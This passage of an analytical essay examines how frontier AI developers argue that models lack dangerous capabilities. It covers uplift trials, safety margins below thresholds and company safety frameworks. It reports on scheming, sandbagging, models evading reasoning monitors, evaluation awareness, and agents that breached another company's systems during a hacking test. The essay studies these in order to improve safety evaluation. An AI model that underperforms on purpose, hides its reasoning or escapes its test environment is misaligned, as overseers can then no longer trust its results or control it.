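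Automated tests and human trials can't replace each other. Goemans and colleagues point out that a technically skilled attacker might achieve more by building an agent around the model than by chatting with the model. Evidence from biology supports this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with novices can therefore underestimate what someone could achieve by letting the same model work alone.

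### A trial in a real laboratory

In principle, an uplift trial is the most direct evidence, because it compares what people achieve with and without the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results did not know which group each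 sample came from.

The main measure was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). People with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

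Citing the main result as proof of inability would reverse the burden of proof. In a drug trial, "no significant difference" counts against the company, which has to show that its drug works. In an inability argument, it would count in the developer's favour, and a smaller trial would make it easier to obtain. The relevant number is the upper limit of the confidence interval. Comparing the two groups on the core tasks gives an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that more than double a novice's chance of success.

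The trial was too small for this purpose because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual approximation, a trial with a completion rate of 6.6 per cent would need roughly 660 people in each group before its upper limit typically fell to 1.5, even if the models gave no help. Very few organisations could run a laboratory trial on that scale for every new model.

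The result also went out of date quickly. The researchers warn that it is not an estimate of the worst case, partly because users and models will improve. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to see where they had gone wrong. Some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill were the models' mistakes. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the model group had requested the right DNA fragments for the assembly task, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many had also requested wrong fragments. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, which makes the success rate 41 per cent, about twice what the first count implied. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so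 a safety case that cited the trial as evidence about a 2026 model would be relying on errors that developers have since fixed.

### From the scores back to the top claim

The developer then works back up the chain from the scores, first inferring from a low score that the model cannot do the task. This inference fails if the test understated the model's ability, either because the testers made too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed. The AI Security Institute, for example, limits models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task so that it can compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Even if the scores are sound, the developer still needs the proxies to be adequate, the tested risk models to be the easiest, and the list of risk models to be complete.

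Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as either true or false, and suggested that others assign probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a seven-component fragment of the template. If the conclusion depends on all seven components and they are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each component. For the product to reach 95 per cent, each has to be about 99.3 per cent. A complete safety case has many more components. With fifty at 99.3 per cent each, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70 per cent.

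Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3 per cent confidence in claims about things like future attacks. They also note that the calculation is less demanding if several different lines of evidence support the same claim, because one can fail without undermining the others. A developer who wants a stronger inability argument may therefore gain more from adding a second kind of test for the weakest claim than from adding more questions of the same kind. The calculation also suggests that Goemans and colleagues were right not to put a number on the top claim. They thought that linking test scores to a numerical risk would imply a rigour that nobody yet had.

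### Unable to do harm, or unable to plan in secret

The cyber template is about misuse by people. Researchers have since adapted the method to misalignment, where the worry is a model that pursues its own ends. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a collaboration led by Apollo Research, define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. They break its risk into three factors:

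P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does)

No factor can be greater than 1, so if any one of them is tiny, their product is too. In an argument from scheming inability, the developer claims that the first factor is tiny because the model couldn't work out that people with opposing goals oversee it and then play along with them, evade them or try to change their minds. In an argument from harm inability, the developer claims that the third factor is tiny because the model couldn't cause an unacceptable outcome even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it.

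Being unable to scheme is different from being unable to cause serious harm. A model that writes excellent malware on request but reveals every plan in plain text might be incapable of scheming and still be very dangerous in a criminal's hands. Another model could scheme and hide its intentions well, but achieve little because it is bad at programming, science and persuasion. Scheming inability is the narrower claim, and the argument works only if someone is watching, because it assumes that a model which can't hide its misbehaviour will be caught. Balesni and colleagues add that a malicious person could train a model to slip flaws into software even if the model could never have devised such a plan.

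Some arguments establish an inability indirectly, by showing that the model lacks a necessary capability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes this for manipulation, where a direct test needs human subjects. The developer could instead test whether the model understands its own situation, plans strategically and can reason about other people's beliefs. These tests are cheaper, but they add the inference that the harm requires the capability being tested.

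Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on that inference. It argued that a misaligned model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and stealth equal to that of the best humans to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged the premise about stealth with two accidents. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, normal checks missed a bad change to a privileged system, even though nobody was hiding it. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike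 outage exceeds it, which is enough to show that severe harm does not always require stealth.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. In terms of the cyber template, the tasks were not convincing proxies for those abilities.

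Inability claims differ in scope as well as in subject. An absolute claim is that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, while a limited claim is only that it couldn't do so in one deployment. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with superhuman powers of persuasion that people use only as a classifier, with no room to write out its reasoning. The model can't persuade anyone in that deployment because it can only choose between labels. Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument, whereas Balesni and colleagues regard control arguments as a form of inability argument that takes safeguards into account.

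A claim limited to a specific deployment is easier to support, but it holds only while the deployment stays as described. It is useless for a model that anyone can download, because users can give the model any tools they like and remove its safeguards. It also becomes less reliable as models become more autonomous, since a sufficiently capable agent might acquire the missing tools itself.

### As the scores approach the threshold

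For a weak model, inability is the easiest sound argument to make, because the developer doesn't have to show that any safeguard works or predict how the model will behave when unmonitored. Most of the evidence comes from tests that large developers already run, and if a model fails nearly all of the easiest tasks, small errors in the pass mark or the choice of tasks won't change the conclusion. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) discusses the view that testing can stop once such an argument succeeds, and objects that tests should also help companies and governments plan ahead. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it would not strengthen the case for releasing this particular model.

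The argument weakens well before a model reaches the threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which accompanied the paper, explains that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold. Testers become less sure that the tasks represent the real ability, that the threshold is in the right place and that the model is not underperforming on purpose. These doubts also applied when the model scored close to zero, but the score was then far enough below the threshold for the argument to hold despite them.

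In cybersecurity, the gap closed within about two years. The template's main example sets its threshold at apprentice level. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half of them in 2025. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of the institute's longest puzzles on every attempt. Each puzzle would take a human expert more than eight hours. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and by routes the network's designers had not planted.

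Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several caveats. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first caveat doesn't support an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. The other two made the test easier than a real attack on a well-defended company, so they leave some doubt about what the model could do there. But the developer has to show that the model could not carry out such an attack, so that doubt no longer helps the developer.

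A developer in this position has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, and that argument will also contain inability claims. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a filter that stops people from using the model to do harm. The filter addresses misuse by people, so the developer also has to argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm intentionally. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model can't disguise that reasoning or reason without writing it down. Red-teaming the safeguards assumes that the model is no better at defeating them than the red team is.

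How much of the old argument to keep is a matter of judgement. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety case that relies mainly on control measures but inherits a branch from DeepMind's inability case. Many of the objections to that branch would be fatal if it stood alone, but they matter less here because the rest of the case doesn't depend on it. The branch's two main claims rest on the same kind of proxy test, so they can't count as independent support for each other. The authors see strong reasons to remove the branch. Removing it would make the safety case easier to review, but the case would still need evidence that the model cannot get round its oversight measures.

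## How sure one must be that a model is below a threshold

An inability argument weakens as a model's scores rise towards the threshold, so the developer has to decide how far below it they must stay. This safety margin has to cover whatever a raw score leaves out: ability that the testers failed to draw out, improvement before anyone tests again, and luck in which tasks were on the test. The requirement is an inequality:

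measured score + elicitation gap + expected growth + sampling error < threshold

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is how many points the measured score falls below what the most skilled likely user could get from the model.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer sets its threshold at 50 per cent on a test of 100 tasks. It estimates that its testers missed 10 points and that scores will rise by 8 points before the next test. It calculates the sampling error with the standard formula for a one-sided 95 per cent limit, 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured score and n is the number of tasks.

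| Percentage points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 22 | 30 |
| Elicitation gap | 10 | 10 |
| Expected growth | 8 | 8 |
| Sampling error | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Total | 46.8 | 55.5 |
| Below the threshold of 50? | Yes | No |

Model B fails although it scored 20 points below the threshold. With these allowances, the highest passing score is 24 per cent. A longer test would help Model B only a little, because its total would be 48 even with no sampling error. The developer would need more than 1,400 tasks to bring the total below 50.

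The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are really 20 groups of five near-copies, a model will tend to pass or fail each group as a whole, and the test is worth only about 20 tasks. Model A's sampling error then rises to 15.2 points and its total to 55.2, so it fails too. (For a model that solves nothing, the formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong. The 3/n rule gives about three points.)

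The allowances of 10 and 8 points are estimates. Suppose the true elicitation gap could be as high as 15 points and growth as high as 12. If the errors are independent, they will rarely all be large at once, and the developer can combine them as √(6.8² + 5² + 4²), or about 9.4 points. Model A's total is then 49.4, which just passes. But the errors may have a common cause. For example, a team too rushed to try good prompts may also be too rushed to notice how fast the models are improving. In the worst case the errors add up, and Model A's total is 55.8, which fails.

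### What the testers did not draw out

A developer can estimate the elicitation gap by testing the same model twice, once with ordinary effort and once with the best prompts, tools and budget the developer can manage. The difference is a minimum estimate of the gap, since someone outside the company may later get better results from the model.

Allowing more attempts can by itself raise a model's score a great deal. Suppose Model A's 22 per cent comes from one attempt at each task. If each attempt at any task had an independent 22 per cent chance of success, the model would solve 52.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts and 92 per cent within ten, but if it always solved the same 22 tasks, further attempts would add nothing. Real models fall between these extremes, and a developer can find out where by running each task several times. Retries help an attacker most when it is easy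 to tell whether an attempt worked, for example when a program either opens a locked file or doesn't. In such cases, an allowance of ten points could be far too small.

Practical limits on testing often hold scores down, as with the AI Security Institute's limit on tokens per task. Testers may also be short of time. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some said they were getting far less time to study models before release. Less testing time probably widens the gap between a model's score and what it can do, so it calls for a larger allowance.

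Outside testers can partly make up for this by asking the developer what it knows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" during its evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) added a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher to its tests. Testers can use these methods to learn if a company's own staff get much better results than they did, as long as the staff answer fully.

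### How much the model will improve before the next test

A safety case for one fixed model needs to allow only for the better tools and prompts that people build around the model once it is in use. A developer that relies on one round of tests to cover every model it trains before the next round must also allow for those new models.

Eight points is a small allowance. On the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, the success rate of leading models rose by about 40 points between early 2024 and 2025. At that pace, models gain eight points in two to five months. Scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising fastest around the middle. On a standard logistic curve, a model at 50 per cent is improving almost 1.5 times as fast as it was at 22 per cent. A developer that draws a straight line through its early, low scores will therefore expect to reach the threshold later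 than it does.

The pace of improvement can change. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how quickly the company was improving its models, mainly using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the developer in the example had based its eight points on the old pace, it would now need about 15, and Model A's total would rise from 46.8 to 54. Testing about twice as often would restore the margin.

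That estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. But forecasters had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A general index can also miss a jump in the ability that matters. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, was just 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. A single new model would have exceeded an allowance of eight points for growth on that test. Developers should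 estimate growth from the test that defines the threshold, and include models that they have not released.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test saturates when models solve nearly everything in it. Two models that each score 98 per cent may differ greatly in ability, so the developer can no longer use the test to measure growth. If the threshold is within the test's range, a model that saturates the test has crossed it. If the threshold is beyond the hardest tasks, the score doesn't show whether the model has crossed it, and the developer can't use the inequality because no measured score corresponds to the threshold.

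METR's work on time horizons shows how this happens. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. A person takes about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier, for example, and about four hours to train an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it. The Decoder reported that when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. METR called measurements in this range unstable and stopped giving precise estimates there.

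A model that failed all five tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 45 per cent on tasks of that kind, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that limit to 10 per cent, the model would have to fail all of 29 tasks. An expert would need at least 464 hours to do all 29 once, and the next model might solve them all.

One way around the problem is to use tasks with no maximum score. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on work that is easy to verify. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a contest in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder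 to measure.

Developers can also look at what models are already doing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much of its AI research is done by AI. These figures describe the real activity, so they avoid the problem of imperfect proxy tasks. But a developer can measure how much a model contributes to its research only after giving the model to its researchers, so these figures can't support the decision to give them the model.

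### Models that hold back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Unlike sampling error, it need not average out over more tasks. Suppose a model could score 55 per cent but deliberately scores 22. On 100 tasks it passes with a total of 46.8, like Model A. On 10,000 tasks, the sampling error shrinks to 0.7 points and the total falls to 40.7, so the developer becomes surer of the false conclusion that the model is below the threshold.

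Poor elicitation, like sandbagging, biases test results, and adding tasks doesn't fix either problem. Better prompts and tools usually fix poor elicitation, but a model that is sandbagging may continue to do so however good the prompts are. The developer also can't estimate from experience how much allowance to make for sandbagging, because successful sandbagging leaves no record of its size. The claim that the model is trying therefore needs its own evidence, since the rest of the inequality can't show that the model is below the threshold if that claim is false.

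Developers can get some evidence of whether a model is holding back by training it briefly on correct solutions to a few tasks. If its score on other tasks then rises by much more than so little training could explain, it was probably holding back. Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, partly because an automated review of its reasoning found no sign of this. The same review caught many cases of cheating, which is some reassurance that it could detect misconduct.

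Written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI found that models in its GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, but largely in tests that instructed them to, so the results do not show that the models do this by choice. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions.

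A model might also hold back because it objects to the work. Suppose a model completes 30 per cent of a set of coding tasks when told they are ordinary research, but only 20 per cent when told the same tasks are weapons research, and it neither refuses the weapons work nor says that it is holding back.

Changing only the description would then hide a third of the model's ability, and the ten-point difference would use up the whole elicitation allowance given to Models A and B. The low score would reflect the model's ethical restraints, which someone who stole the model might train away. A developer can test for this by running the same tasks with several different descriptions.

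Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a related problem. It distorts the result of a capability test only if the model has some reason to score badly, but it directly undermines an alignment test, which is meant to show how the model behaves when it thinks its actions are real. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

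The figure reduces what good behaviour can prove, but it is not evidence of deception, because a model can suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway. Suppose a tester sees no misconduct in 1,000 trials, and the model considers the possibility of a test in 960 of them. If the tester counts all the trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the rate of misconduct. If only the other 40 resemble real use, the limit is 7.5 per cent. Even those 40 may not be safe to count, because a model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down. GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transformer pointed out that the true rate may be higher still, because Astra puts less of its thinking into words. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, doubted the value of its own tests for this reason.

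Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes. Mowshowitz objects that the evidence against covert capabilities comes largely from evaluations, which a model with such capabilities might recognise. He still thinks the company's conclusion is probably true for now.

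### Automated AI research, February to November 2026

Anthropic faced most of these difficulties when it assessed whether its models could automate AI research. A model that could do so would speed up the development of its successors, leaving less time to test them and build safeguards.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it relied on a survey of 16 employees. Asking them made sense because people who use a model at work see it succeed and fail at real research rather than at a proxy, and would probably notice if it could do their jobs.

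But the lowest answer they could choose was "less than 50%". Someone whose estimate was 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone whose estimate was 49 per cent, so even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence that the risk was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the coarse answer options, the small sample and the framing of the survey, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

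That left 15 answers to the question. Even if all 15 had been negative and had come from a random sample of staff, up to 18 per cent of the company might have answered differently. A larger survey would have narrowed that range but would not have corrected a misjudgement that most of the staff shared.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up research substantially before it can replace researchers, and the speedup could contribute to the same danger.

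METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. But by the time of the review, Opus 4.6 was already in public use, METR had evaluated it, and there were no public reports of it automating any key field. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but its report did not provide adequate assurance, and the additional evidence came too late to support the decision to release the model.

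By August, the pressing question was whether AI was speeding up AI progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in Anthropic's July policy as two conditions. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

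Anthropic's August report, which covered models up to 15 July, kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) noted that the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web) reported that the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability, and that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. According to the same article, Anthropic acknowledged that this had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than twofold.

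It was right not to infer a doubling of progress from the amount of code Claude wrote. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, explains why with a simple model. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, so researchers would have to become about four to nine times as productive. In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only 20 to 30 per cent.

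Because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra thinks sustaining a doubled pace might require about a tenfold gain in labour. Anthropic's staff were informally reporting gains of about twelvefold from internal models. Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

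METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous. METR also found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

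METR had much better evidence than in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had relied on the company's report alone. This time, METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks and computing power. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check the central judgement.

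Some of the uncertainty favours Anthropic. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, and it is unclear how they relate to wider ability. The earlier period that METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration since then look larger than it was. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

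None of this provides a margin below the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an upper limit of 2.8 cannot show that the true value is below 2. If the interval stayed proportionally as wide, the estimate would have to be below about 1.4 before Anthropic could rule out a doubling. Its central estimate in August was just under 2, so it could properly have claimed only that it did not know whether it had crossed the threshold.

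## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

A developer has to decide what to do with a model even when it doesn't know whether the model has crossed a threshold. AI companies describe how they make this decision in safety frameworks, which are published policies that list dangerous capabilities and the measures each one requires. The leading companies' frameworks have four parts in common: a written description of a capability, a test that warns when a model may have it, a formal decision that the model has it (the designation), and a required response.

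One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon. OpenAI runs automated tests on proxy tasks and decides in advance which scores would be a warning. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If it decides the model has crossed the threshold, staff propose safeguards and the group assesses whether they are good enough. The company's top leadership makes the final decision.

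Only the warning score is a number. The group uses its judgement to decide on a designation based on the score, and again to decide whether the safeguards suffice. Most disputes about the frameworks concern one of these two judgements.

### High and Critical at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on legal requirements but kept the framework as the foundation, and it was still applying the framework's definitions that September. The definitions cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They concern harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing danger of that size, and Critical if it would create a new kind of danger "with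 no ready precedent".

In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model meets at least one of two conditions:

- With tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
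- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it "only a high level desired goal".

The first condition depends on breadth, so a single attack would not meet it, however brilliant. One attack might meet the second condition, which depends on originality.

OpenAI has to protect a High model against theft while developing it and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because keeping it in-house no longer contains the danger. An employee could misuse it, or the model could break out of its test environment and attack OpenAI's infrastructure. In 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's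 hacking tests compromised another company's systems.

If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had specified none when it published the rule, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Critical and tracked levels at Google DeepMind

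Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before any external launch, which analyzes in detail how the company has reduced the risk to "manageable levels". The framework's third version (September 2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Such a model would probably work on its own successors, so a misaligned one could do damage even if the company never released it.

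The same version added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model that someone could use to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Five months earlier, OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. Two companies with similar products therefore disagree about whether manipulation should have a threshold.

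In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels in some fields to help it notice and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. These levels may also partly serve as a safety margin. When a model reaches one, the company is warned that the critical level may be near and has time to write the safety case before it needs one.

### From safety levels to risk reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls, and committed the company not to train or deploy a model without them. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still uses names such as ASL-3 for existing protections, but it does not list required controls for future models because the company found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the argument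 that a developer should be able to make at each threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk.

The rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. For each threshold, the policy therefore lists Anthropic's own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

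Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The upper one, revised in May 2026, concerns new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. The baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each model with the one before might find only a small increase in danger every time. OpenAI's biological threshold also uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

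At the lower threshold, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. At the upper threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, but its public recommendation for the industry is much stricter than what it promises to do itself. It recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably, which would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND.

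Models can reach the threshold for AI research in two ways. They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of progress could double, which is the case Cotra analysed. For the second, the earlier pace has to span at least three generations of models. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together usually bring a ninefold gain in a year, a year at double pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

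In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model crosses the threshold only if the overall pace of progress rises. Suppose progress would have halved because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI tools kept it at its old rate. AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

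OpenAI's comparable threshold is much higher. A model becomes Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. In the example above, a year at five times the pace would bring a gain of 9⁵ (about 59,000) times. The two thresholds use different baselines, but a model could easily cross Anthropic's and remain far below OpenAI's. METR thought the July models might have crossed Anthropic's.

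On sabotage by a misaligned model, Anthropic's policy comes closer than the others to a rule linking evidence to capability. While such sabotage is merely plausible, the developer's argument can be "relatively simple" and rely on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the model's propensities. Once AI can automate research, the analysis should meet "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems may have produced much of the evidence and might have manipulated it.

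| Threshold | Evidence needed to stay below it | Safeguards above it | Standard of proof for the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology or cybersecurity | Scores below preset warning levels, and the advisory group's judgement | Security during development; misuse safeguards before release; in cybersecurity, misalignment safeguards before large internal use | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk; no figure |
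| OpenAI: Critical in any field | As above, with deeper studies if the group asks for them | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards, which must then cover development too | The same phrase; no figure |
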